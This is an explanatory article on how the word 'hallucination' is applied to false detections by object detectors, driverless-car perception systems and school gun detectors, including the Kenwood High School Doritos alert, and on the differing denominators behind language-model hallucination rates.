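The paper's headline figure is a 91% reduction for the driving detector, from 1,367 boxes to 127, with both retraining and the filter. Retraining alone cut the total to 218, an 84% reduction. The method also worked on two other types of detector, though not always as well. For one of them, RT-DETR with the VOC classes, retraining alone cut the count on the Far set by only 39%.

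Retraining lowered the driving detector's mean average precision (mAP), the standard measure of accuracy on listed objects, by about one percentage point. The filter, at its usual setting, also rejects 5% of the boxes on familiar pictures.

A small fall in mAP can also hide a larger fall in recall, the share of listed objects that the detector finds. Before retraining Faster R-CNN, the team changed its final step to drop any box that scored higher as background than as a listed class. On driving scenes, mAP fell only from 26.4% to 25.2%, but recall fell from 71.6% to 63.9%. The share of boxes that were correct rose from 61.3% to 76.2%. Wu and colleagues note that most of the dropped boxes were false and that many of them involved small, partly hidden or badly lit objects. Even so, having fewer false labels may not justify a car missing more pedestrians.

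### Older names for the same fault

Confident labels for unfamiliar things had several names before "hallucination". In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) created "fooling images" by searching for patterns that a classifier would label with high confidence. Some looked like television static to people, but the classifier labelled them as familiar objects, such as a lion, with 99.99% confidence. Dhamija and colleagues use the term "open-set" error for cases where a system meets classes that were not in its training data. "Overconfidence" means that the confidence score is too high, which can happen with familiar objects too.

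| Name | What the picture contains | What counts as the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling image | A pattern designed to trick the classifier | A confident label |
| Open-set error | A real object that is not on the list | A label from the list |
| Overconfidence | Anything | Scores that are higher than the share of correct answers |
| Hallucination, as Wu and colleagues count it | No listed object | Any box that scores above 0.25 |

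The older terms describe the error more precisely. Montoya and colleagues, for example, measure open-set error as the share of unlisted objects that receive a listed label. If a set of pictures contains 200 unlisted objects and the detector gives 30 of them listed labels, the rate is 15%. Detecting a bird in an empty patch of leaves would not change this rate, but it would add one to the hallucination count.

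### Missing saddles and mislabelled horses

"Hallucination" does fit one kind of detector error well, which is reporting an object that isn't there. In *Hallucination In Object Detection*, Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021) used 10,000 photographs of bicycles, many of which lacked parts such as a saddle or a wheel. Annotators marked where each missing part would have been. The researchers trained three detectors on 8,000 of the photographs and tested them on the rest. YOLOv3 and RetinaNet reported about 20% of the missing parts as present in roughly the marked place (an IOU of at least 0.5), and Faster R-CNN reported 14%.

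These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because "missing" included parts that were hidden from view. A saddle under a plastic bag is still there, so reporting it may be correct. But a saddle reported above a bare seat post is a fabrication, because the detector gives it a definite position and the picture shows that the bicycle doesn't have one. It probably came from the detector's prior about how bicycles look, much as the eyebrows in Baker and Kanade's enlarged faces came from other photographs.

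The training photographs also included bicycles with missing parts, so these errors did not require extrapolation. A definition of hallucination limited to out-of-distribution inputs would therefore exclude the clearest examples of fabrication by a detector. Wu and colleagues recognise that hallucination can also happen on familiar inputs, but study only unfamiliar ones.

Some of their own cases also involve absent objects. Many of the false bird detections were in green, wooded scenes, and maps of the network's activity highlighted the vegetation, probably because so many birds in the training pictures had trees behind them.

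"Mislabelled object" describes the elephant that a detector labels a horse better than "hallucination" does, because the box does contain a large, four-legged animal and only the label is wrong. Like the mannequin in the security camera example, this is a failure of extrapolation. Some of the errors that remained after retraining are barely errors, such as a narrow bench labelled as a chair and a white tiger cub labelled as a cat.

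The distinction affects what engineers should do. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues tested a driving detector on pictures of horses, which it had no category for. It drew more than 1,000 boxes labelled "pedestrian". After retraining with 100 other horse pictures as background, it drew about 300. This greatly reduces the hallucination count, but the detector may now report nothing where a horse is standing. Braking for a horse labelled "pedestrian" at least avoids hitting it, while braking for a phantom object on an empty road avoids no collision.

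Removing the box is the right correction when there is no saddle, but for a horse in the road it would be better to keep the box and change the label to "unknown object". Montoya and colleagues warn that overlooking an unlisted object can be as dangerous as mislabelling it. They recommend also reporting the share of unlisted objects that a system finds and marks as unknown. On this measure, a detector that avoided hallucinations by never drawing a box would score zero.

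## Driverless cars: every perception fault under one name

A false label from a driverless car's object detector can make the car stop suddenly, but so can several other parts of the system. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the surroundings. Perception software, including the object detector, uses these recordings to list nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Planning software predicts how the objects will move and chooses a path, and control software operates the steering, throttle and brakes.

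### Where faults enter

Some faults are sensor artefacts. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insect on a car's rear camera. The software that combined the camera images into an all-round view showed a giant fly blocking the surroundings. With radar, a metal bridge can return a strong echo that looks like an obstacle in the lane.

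Calibration drift is harder to notice because the picture stays sharp and the software still labels objects correctly. Heat or a knock can turn a camera slightly in its mount, and the software then places every object in the wrong direction. With an error of 5°, a vehicle 50 metres ahead appears about 4.4 metres to one side, which is more than a typical lane's width.

The perception software can also choose the wrong label. One driving detector, for example, labelled horses as pedestrians. An overloaded processor or a slow connection can also make the software produce a correct list too late. At 54 kilometres per hour, a car moves 3 metres during a delay of a fifth of a second.

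Even a correct and timely list can lead to a bad decision. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings describes a June 2022 crash involving a Cruise robotaxi. As the robotaxi was turning left, its software correctly detected an oncoming Prius but wrongly predicted that it would turn too, though the Prius was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped in the middle of the intersection, and the Prius hit it.

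### What the phantom-braking records show

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes suddenly with nothing in its way. The name describes the car's behaviour but not what the software detected. Most official records of it concern driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, with a person at the wheel.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y for unexpected braking in February 2022. Its opening record, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints. By the time NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for data that May, it had 758. It closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, without requiring Tesla to do anything. Its closing record, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints. Adding Tesla's own reports and removing duplicates gives about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, with no crashes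 or injuries.

In a typical complaint, the car was travelling at highway speed and lost 10 to 20 miles per hour in one to three seconds. That deceleration ranges from about 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking, to about 9, which is close to the hardest an ordinary car can brake. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Most overrode the braking with the accelerator. The braking happened only when they were using cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driving systems, and NHTSA treats it as separate from automatic emergency braking.

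Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA judged the danger to drivers to be low, but it says closing the investigation is not a finding that no defect exists. Complaints are a rough measure of how often the braking happened, because surges coincided with a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation.

Honda's cases involve automatic emergency braking and look more dangerous. Carrier Management (2024) reported that NHTSA had moved an investigation of about 3 million Hondas to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. The agency had received 2,876 complaints, and reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* records another engineering analysis, which covers 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports and lists 475 reports and three crashes. According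 to the agency summary reprinted in *Forward Collision Avoidance*, Honda responded that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. If so, some of these reports may describe braking that the engineers intended.

### How often driverless cars brake for nothing

The evidence on driverless cars comes mainly from crash reports. Cummings studied more than 200 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars over two years. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), another vehicle had rear-ended the driverless car in nearly half of them, about twice the proportion for human drivers. Cummings suspects phantom braking in many of these cases.

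Estimates of how many driverless-car crashes involved false detections differ widely. Land Line reports that in about half of the crashes, a car detected something that wasn't there. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, attributes about 10% of crashes to missed objects and twice as many, or about 20%, to false ones, but adds that the exact number is unknown. Land Line's figure may count every car hit from behind as a case of phantom braking, even if the car had stopped for a good reason.

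Later data also show that driverless cars can have a high proportion of rear-end crashes and still be hit from behind less often than human-driven cars. In *Rise of the machines*, Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often.

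Both findings can be true. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, and in 25 of them another vehicle hits them from behind. At Waymo's rates, driverless cars would have 32 crashes over the same distance, including 15 hits from behind. The proportion rises from 25% to 47%, though the number falls from 25 to 15. If "rate" means collisions per mile, Cummings's earlier statement in IEEE Spectrum that self-driving cars have about twice the rate of rear-end collisions does not hold for these Waymo cars. Whether it holds for the other companies is unknown. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate the others' crash rates.

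### Cummings's comparison with language models

Cummings calls false detections in cars "hallucinations" and argues that they resemble the errors of chatbots. A language model guesses the next word from patterns in its training text, and a car's software guesses what is in front of it from a database of labelled pictures. Neither understands the situation as a person would, and small changes in the input can change the result, such as rewording a question or driving the same stretch of road when the sun is at a different angle. In both cases, Cummings says, experts disagree about why the errors happen and how to prevent them.

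The best example for this argument is a crash she classifies as a missed detection. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise said its model had used the dimensions of a normal bus to guess where the back of this one would be. The lidar had detected the back correctly, but the model discarded that data in favor of its prior about buses, much as a language model can give a familiar but wrong answer when the correct one is in the document it is summarizing.

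The comparison is weaker in other respects. Cummings says that neural networks give different outputs each time, even for the same input. This is true of a chatbot that samples its words, but a trained detector normally returns the same boxes for the same image. When a car behaves differently at noon and at dusk, the obvious explanation is that the image has changed. Cummings also distinguishes generative AI from object detection, and notes that a self-driving car need not contain any generative AI. Later in the same paper, which argues against using generative AI in weapons, she treats "hallucinations" as another word for "predictive errors" in all neural networks, which includes a car's perception errors along with every other wrong prediction.

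Her list of suspected causes also contains several kinds of fault. A low sun that washes out the camera image causes a sensor artefact, mistaking a shadow for a vehicle is a false positive, and systematic overconfidence is miscalibration, so no single repair would fix all three.

### Braking without a false object

Some phantom braking may involve no false detection. If a map gives a highway the speed limit of the road beside it, cruise control may slow the car even though the cameras, radar and detector are working properly.

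The threshold for braking can have the same effect. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that an obstacle is ahead, and engineers consider hitting a real obstacle 100 times as bad as braking for nothing. Braking has the lower expected cost when

100 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. At p = 2%, the car should brake, and if its estimates are well calibrated, there will be nothing there 98 times out of 100. The software has correctly estimated that an obstacle is unlikely and brakes anyway because the risk is serious. A real system would take several images before deciding, and would count the danger of a collision from behind. But some false braking is the price of catching nearly every real obstacle. Raising the threshold reduces it and increases the chance of braking too late.

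The Tesla records fit several of these explanations. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. The switch removed an independent check on whether a dark patch was a solid object. Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to address unexpected braking, and reports eventually fell. The agency does not say whether the updates changed the detector, a threshold or something else, or what, if anything, the software had detected in the shadows. The public record therefore doesn't establish whether these events were hallucinations.

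### Testing the effects of six faults

Nascimento and colleagues deliberately leave the cause out of their definition of hallucination. They want to know what happens when the planning software receives a false picture of the road, whichever component caused it. Safety engineers have long tested systems by introducing faults, but usually in a particular sensor or program, so a test designed for one car may not suit another. Nascimento and colleagues instead alter the list of objects that the perception software outputs, and they call every such alteration a hallucination.

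The simulator tests covered six types of perception fault. The driverless car starts 250 metres from a one-way street with no traffic signals and has to cross it. Five vehicles with right of way approach along that street at up to 54 kilometres per hour. The control software predicts when there will be a gap in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in the middle of it. A run ends when the car gets across, causes a collision or stops for good because it finds no safe gap.

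The six types had 20 versions in total, such as different camera angles or different target vehicles. The team ran each version at five frequencies, from 1% to 50%, and as both an intermittent and a permanent fault. This made 200 combinations, with about 50 runs of each. After discarding invalid runs, the team had 18,356 crossings, 9,661 with faults and 8,695 without.

The perception module read the vehicles' true positions directly from the simulator, and a program then falsified them according to fixed rules. The simulation contained no AI perception model. This is a reasonable way to test how the rest of the car responds, but it provides no evidence about how often AI produces any of these errors.

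Overall, faults multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 and reduced the average distance to the nearest crossing vehicle by 1.60 metres, or 18.6%. The results by type were:

| Fault | What the control software receives | Odds of collision (1 = no fault) | Average loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | No sign of a real vehicle | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | Nothing from one strip of the view | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
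| Angular drift | Vehicles rotated to one side | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
| Phantom object | A vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
| Latency | Positions that are out of date | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | Vehicles shifted from their true positions | 1.46 | 1.52 m |

If one in 100 normal crossings ended in a collision, an odds ratio of 5.20 would raise that to about five in 100. The figure for linear drift could easily be due to chance (p = 0.278). Hiding real vehicles was much more dangerous than latency or drift, which the paper's abstract singles out as dangerous.

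The ranking depends heavily on the particular crossing. Traffic came from the left, and turning the camera 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by about seven, but none of the leftward turns had a clear effect. The figure of 2.52 for angular drift is an average over both directions. A delay of 40 simulation cycles tripled the odds, while a delay of 20 had no clear effect. When the team grouped missed and phantom vehicles by which car they involved, faults with the first car multiplied the odds by 6.09, while faults with the third multiplied them by 0.24. The paper lists the second result among the increases, though a ratio below 1 means fewer collisions. Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge that other roads and control systems would probably give different results.

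The test also probably understates the danger of phantom objects. All five of the other vehicles were on the street the car was crossing, so none could hit it from behind when it braked, which is the most common danger in Cummings's account of phantom braking. If a phantom made the car stop permanently, the run ended without a collision.

How dangerous a fault is also depends on how often it happens, and the sources disagree about that. Nascimento and colleagues describe missed detections as the most frequent failure among the major operators, based on a selection of reported incidents. Cummings attributes twice as many crashes to false detections as to missed ones. Her figure is more useful for comparing the two because she counted crashes in a federal database, but it doesn't show how serious the crashes were.

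### What a common test leaves out

This method is useful because the same test works for a car with only cameras and one that also has radar and lidar. A regulator could run it without knowing how a company's detector works. Engineers could also test how a car responds to a new kind of false information before anyone knows what might cause it. A car that collides whenever a vehicle disappears from its list for half a second has a serious weakness, regardless of why the vehicle disappeared.

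Engineers can't tell from a failed test what to repair. A vehicle may be missing from the list because the detector never learned to recognise vehicles like it, the lens was dirty or two components were out of step. Retraining is the obvious remedy only in the first case. "Hallucination" suggests a fault in the AI, which could lead engineers to start with retraining even when the camera is loose. "Missed detection" and "latency" at least describe what went wrong with the output, and the experiment would work equally well if all six faults were called "perception faults".

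Several of these faults also fall outside the definition that Nascimento and colleagues borrow from psychology, in which hallucinations are perception failures that occur "without corresponding external stimuli" but have "the same force and clarity as genuine perceptions". A phantom vehicle fits this definition, but a missed vehicle doesn't, because there is a stimulus and no perception. The giant fly doesn't fit either, since a real fly was the stimulus. Latency and drift also involve real stimuli, because the car perceives actual vehicles late or in the wrong place.

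The definition can cover these cases if an empty road counts as a perception. Control software with no record of a vehicle treats the space as free, so the car responds to a clear road that does not exist. Similarly, software that erases a lesion from a scan has to fill the area with something else. An out-of-date position also puts a vehicle where there no longer is one. But this reading would cover any other error in an object's position, speed or label, so "hallucination" would once again mean any perception error.

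It does suggest one useful repair that doesn't depend on the cause. Perception software can mark a blocked part of its view as unknown, and the planning software can then slow or stop the car until the view improves. The car would still have a blind region but would no longer treat it as clear road.

### Projected pedestrians

Nascimento and colleagues left deliberate attacks for later work, but such attacks show another ambiguity in their definition. *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes experiments by researchers at Ben-Gurion University in 2020. They projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla Model X braked for it. They also inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement like those a digital billboard might show. An image lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and one lasting an eighth of a second fooled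 a Mobileye driver-assistance device.

In these experiments, the camera correctly records real light, but the person the software reports is not there. This is a perception without a stimulus only if "stimulus" means the reported object rather than the light that reaches the camera. By that definition, so is a vehicle that the software reports where there is only a shadow.

"Illusion" is a better word than "hallucination" for the projected pedestrian, as it is for the chalk drawings of pits that fool depth estimators, and "attack" also identifies the cause. Training the detector on more ordinary pedestrians would not help, and might make it more likely to mistake the picture for a person.

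The researchers' remedy was a set of four small neural networks that check whether an object's light, context, surface and depth look real. Using only the camera, it had a true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives in their tests. Radar or lidar can also reveal that a projected pedestrian is flat. The Tesla in the experiment had radar and still braked, so an extra sensor helps only if the software can use its readings to reject what the camera detects. Engineers have reason to be cautious about this, because the Cruise car hit the bus after its software rejected a correct reading from another sensor.

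## School gun detectors: a false alarm at 90% confidence

A school's gun detector only sends a message, and people decide how to respond, whereas a driverless car brakes by itself when its software detects something that isn't there. In one widely reported false alarm, at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on October 20, 2025, armed police handcuffed students who had been eating Doritos.

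### From the alert to the handcuffs

The school's software, Omnilert Gun Detect, searches the video from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that alerts above a set threshold go first to monitoring staff at Omnilert, the Virginia company that makes the software. If they pass an alert on, the school district's safety staff decide whether to call the police.

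The Baltimore Banner published the school officials' timeline. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert sent an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting outside with three friends for a ride home from football practice. Fifteen people received it, five in the school system and ten in the county police department. By 7:06, safety staff had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, the school's principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23.

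Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and issued findings the following month. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that anyone zooming in like this on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

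Other details come from a lawsuit, and no court has tested them. On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the police, the school board, the principal and others. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their complaint, which describes at least six police cars and eight officers, several with guns drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched all four boys and found no weapon, and one of them said, "It's the Omnilert."

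The 90% figure is also an allegation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the complaint says the software flagged the bag as a gun with 90% confidence, and that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it without spotting the mistake. Matthews adds that the students accuse the principal of sending the school's police officer a screenshot of the original footage.

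### What the software got wrong

The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, and disputed the popular story that the software mistook a bag for a gun. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. These accounts are compatible, because the inspector general also mentioned the object's reflective surface. The Guardian's *US student handcuffed after AI system apparently mistook bag of chips* (2025) reports that Allen remembers the pose as "two hands and one finger out".

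On any of these accounts, the software mislabelled a real object that Allen was holding and the camera had recorded, rather than fabricating one. That makes the alert a false positive, but its cause is less clear. If the training pictures included few people holding shiny packets in the evening, the software failed to extrapolate. If glare changed the shape the camera recorded, part of the error was a sensor artefact. Or it may have been an ordinary mistake on familiar material.

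The inspector general had also received complaints that the software targeted students of colour. All four boys are Black. Investigators found no bias in this alert, noting that the software analyses moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That is weak evidence against bias, because software that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes about one group. At night, for example, a camera might show a dark object less distinctly against a dark hand. Testing for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups of students. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white.

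### Why almost every alert can be false

The Kenwood alert alone can't show that the detector was miscalibrated, because even a well-calibrated detector's 90% alerts are false about one time in ten.

The district's wider record gives more reason for doubt. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same set of detections, for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a police call.

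The students' complaint cites this investigation to support its claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this doesn't follow, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A detector that flags a realistic toy gun has recognised the shape correctly, even if the police aren't needed. Still, if most of the forwarded alerts had scores near 90%, those scores greatly overstated the danger. Checking this would require the score of every alert and what each one turned out to show.

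A detector can be very accurate and still produce almost nothing but false alarms, because guns in schools are so rare. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a district's cameras record seven million candidate objects a day, such as phones, umbrellas and hands, and the software wrongly flags one in a million. That makes seven false alarms a day. Suppose also that a real gun appears once in a hundred days and the software always catches it. Over those hundred days, the staff receive 700 false alerts and one true one, so the proportion of alerts that show a gun is

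1 / (1 + 700) ≈ 0.14%

The scores the software attaches to the alerts don't change the proportion. If it labels them all 90%, the scores are badly miscalibrated, even though the software is wrong about only one harmless object in a million.

Even careful engineers could produce such a score. Suppose they calibrate the software on videos in which actors carry guns, and nine out of ten alerts with a score of 90% are correct, so the odds that such an alert shows a gun are 9 to 1. Guns are much rarer relative to harmless lookalikes in the district than in the videos. If they are 6,300 times rarer, the odds fall to 9 to 6,300, or 1 to 700, but the software still gives these alerts a score of 90%.

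Recalibrating the score on the district's own alerts would lower it to 0.14%, but the staff would receive just as many false alarms. Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but the software will then miss more guns. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false alarms to one in ten million objects but causes the software to miss one gun in five. Over a thousand days, the staff would receive 700 false alerts and eight true ones, so nearly 99% of alerts would still be false, and the software would miss two guns.

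In January 2025, a student opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, killing another student. Matthews reports that an injured survivor sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting started. A lower confidence threshold might have helped if the gun was visible but scored too low, but not if it was out of the camera's view. The lawsuit lists camera placement and weapon visibility among the limitations that Omnilert allegedly failed to disclose.

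### What human reviewers add

A person who checks the pictures can remove many false alarms without making the software miss more guns. In the invented example, suppose a reviewer rejects 99% of the false alerts and passes every real one. Seven false alerts then remain for each true one, so the chance that an alert shows a gun rises from 0.14% to 12.5%. A second, equally good reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, leaves 0.07 false alerts for each true one, which raises the chance to about 93%.

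A low threshold can therefore be reasonable for asking a person to look at a picture, which takes a minute, and a much higher one for sending armed police. Manufacturers have long relied on such human checks. In Fortune (2019), an executive at Athena, another maker of gun detectors, expected a new installation to produce two or three false positives per camera per day for security staff to dismiss. On the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted in Baltimore County, that rate would produce 19,000 to 28,500 false positives a day.

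Assuming independence is optimistic, because two people looking at the same misleading picture may make the same mistake. If the complaint is correct, the first review at Kenwood failed and the second worked.

### "False positive" or "hallucination"?

Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" and said that the system "functioned as intended" because its role is to pass possible threats quickly to people for review, according to ArnoldIT's *Cybersecurity Systems and Smart Software* (2025). The two statements don't contradict each other, since the software in the invented example works exactly as intended and still sends 700 false alerts for each true one.

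But this defence fits the software better than the service as a whole. If Omnilert's own reviewers saw the image and forwarded it, one of the human checks the company relies on also failed, and the company was responsible for that check. The claim that it "functioned as intended" also implies that Omnilert has nothing to fix and that the school and the police should make any changes.

The term "hallucination" for this case comes from the technology press. Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025) named Omnilert as the company behind "this high-profile firearms hallucination". The article doesn't define the word, and elsewhere it calls the event an error and a "snafu". "Hallucination" places the blame on the AI and suggests that it detected a gun where there was nothing at all, in which case the natural remedy would be a better model.

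Later in the same article, though, Tom's Hardware hesitates to fault the process, because the police may also have thought the picture showed a gun. If so, "illusion" would be a better word than "hallucination", as it is for the chalk drawings that depth estimators mistake for pits. A better model might still help, but so might brighter lighting or a second camera angle.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its entry on this event, *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon*, includes an AI-generated explanation that attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction". This suggests a defect that engineers could find and fix, but some false alarms are unavoidable at any threshold low enough to catch most guns. In one of the headlines collected there, the cause is instead "human error", which would make staff training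 the obvious fix.

"False positive" is the most accurate of these terms for the software's output, because it means only that the software reported a gun when there was none. It leaves open whether the software makes such mistakes too often. A company can use the term to make an error sound routine, but the term also leads people to ask for the false alarm rate.

### After the cancellation

These words for the software's error don't explain why the police came. People had found the mistake and cancelled the alert by 7:06, but the principal reported it at 7:17, and the police arrived at 7:23.

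The safety staff had concluded that there was no threat, but the principal passed on the original alert without that conclusion. The police told reporters that their officers had responded to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description omitted both the software's uncertainty and the safety staff's conclusion.

Suppose Allen had been holding a bright orange toy gun, and the software had correctly recognised its shape. The safety staff would have cancelled that alert too, but the principal could have missed the cancellation in the same way, and the police would then have arrived with guns drawn. At Kenwood, the false detection started the sequence, but the harm also required people to act on an alert that others had already cancelled.

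"Human error" is also an incomplete explanation, because the design of the messages made the principal's mistake more likely. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see alerts in the same format. The inspector general also recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts and holding training twice a year. Officials said that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but they had no attendance records to prove it. The recommendations would change how people receive and handle alerts, but not the detection software.

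An engineer could print "CANCELLED" across the image itself, so that enlarging it would not hide the warning. The district could also require principals to reach the central safety office before calling the police about an alert.

eSecurity Planet's *AI Misfire* reports that the police department said its officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". The students allege unreasonable searches and false imprisonment. They are seeking damages and a court order to stop the district and the police from using Omnilert until adequate verification and training are in place.

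### A detector without a picture

Staff at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested Wi-AI, a system that would have been harder for people to check. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the company CurvePoint designed it to find concealed weapons without cameras. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry affect how radio waves bounce, and the software looks for patterns it associates with weapons.

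In the trial, the detector mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, and the school switched it off. TechSpot calls these errors "false positives". CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency".

Smith's explanation suggests a sensor artefact, which engineers might fix by moving or shielding the sensors. But the software may have been trained on too few examples of binders and bottles, in which case more training data could help. Or a binder and a gun may change the radio waves in nearly the same way. The measurements would then contain too little information to tell the two apart, just as an incomplete MRI scan can fit both a healthy patient and a sick one. In that case, the school would need a different sensor.

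The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system, but the superintendent said the system was "not near 95%". Even 95% could have been far too low. If 2,000 students enter the school each day and almost none are carrying weapons, a detector that is wrong about 5% of them raises about 100 false alarms a day. If one student brings a weapon once in a hundred days, a detector that never sounded an alarm would be 99.9995% accurate, because it would be right about 199,999 of 200,000 entries. The school would have learned more from two figures, the share of weapons that the detector finds and the number of false alarms per day.

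Smith said that the school was a test site and that the company was not yet supporting operational use. Hempfield kept its walk-through weapons detector throughout, so it did not have to rely on the new system.

In regular use, Wi-AI's alerts would have been harder to check than the one at Kenwood, where safety staff rejected the false alarm after about two minutes with the images. Wi-AI records no images, so unless a camera showed the object, someone would have had to stop and search the student.

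## What a hallucination rate counts

A gun detector that wrongly flags one object in a million can still send alerts that are nearly all false. The first figure divides the false alarms by the number of objects checked, and the second divides them by the number of alerts sent. Published hallucination rates for language models can also differ because they divide by different totals.

Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer the other 20. The 20 wrong answers are 20% of all the questions, 25% of the 80 it attempted and 50% of the 40 it did not get right. Researchers call each of these figures the hallucination rate.

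### Three denominators in current use

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) treats the error rate as the "rate of hallucination" and calculates it over all questions, including those a model refuses to answer. It gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, calculates the rate over only the questions a model attempts. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) does the same and reports wrongful refusals separately.

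Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, leave out the right answers instead:

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly correct + wrong + declined)

Applying all three methods to OpenAI's results shows how much the choice matters:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
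| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of all answers | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers that were not right | 33% | 99% |

The rate for o4-mini is almost three times the other model's when measured as a share of all answers, but only 1.4 times when measured as a share of attempts.

Somebody reading an answer needs to know what share of a model's attempted answers are wrong, because that is the chance that the answer is false. The AA-Omniscience rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't answer correctly, which can be a very different figure. On AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, and GPT-5 got 39%. Haiku therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions (26% of the remaining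 84%), and GPT-5 to about 49%. Leaving partly correct answers aside, 58% of Haiku's answers were false, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero on AA-Omniscience. In one set of standings from Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. By the benchmark's definition, this means it either declined to answer or gave a partly correct answer on 99% of the questions it didn't get fully right. Jackson and colleagues therefore also calculate an index, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The model with 60 right and 20 wrong would score 40. A model that declined everything would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, but all 36 attempted at least 42% of the questions.

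Even specialist writers confuse the denominators. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. It also reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which under that definition would add up to 142% of its answers. The correct denominator is the 46% of responses that were not correct, so wrong answers were 88% of that 46%, or about 40% of the total.

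The benchmarks also differ in which answers they count as hallucinations. Jackson and colleagues check answers against authoritative sources. Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, and treat factual errors as a separate problem. In their example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date, because Paris hosted the 2024 games, but they don't count it as a hallucination. They can't search every model's training data, so they write questions from Wikipedia and assume that the training data included it.

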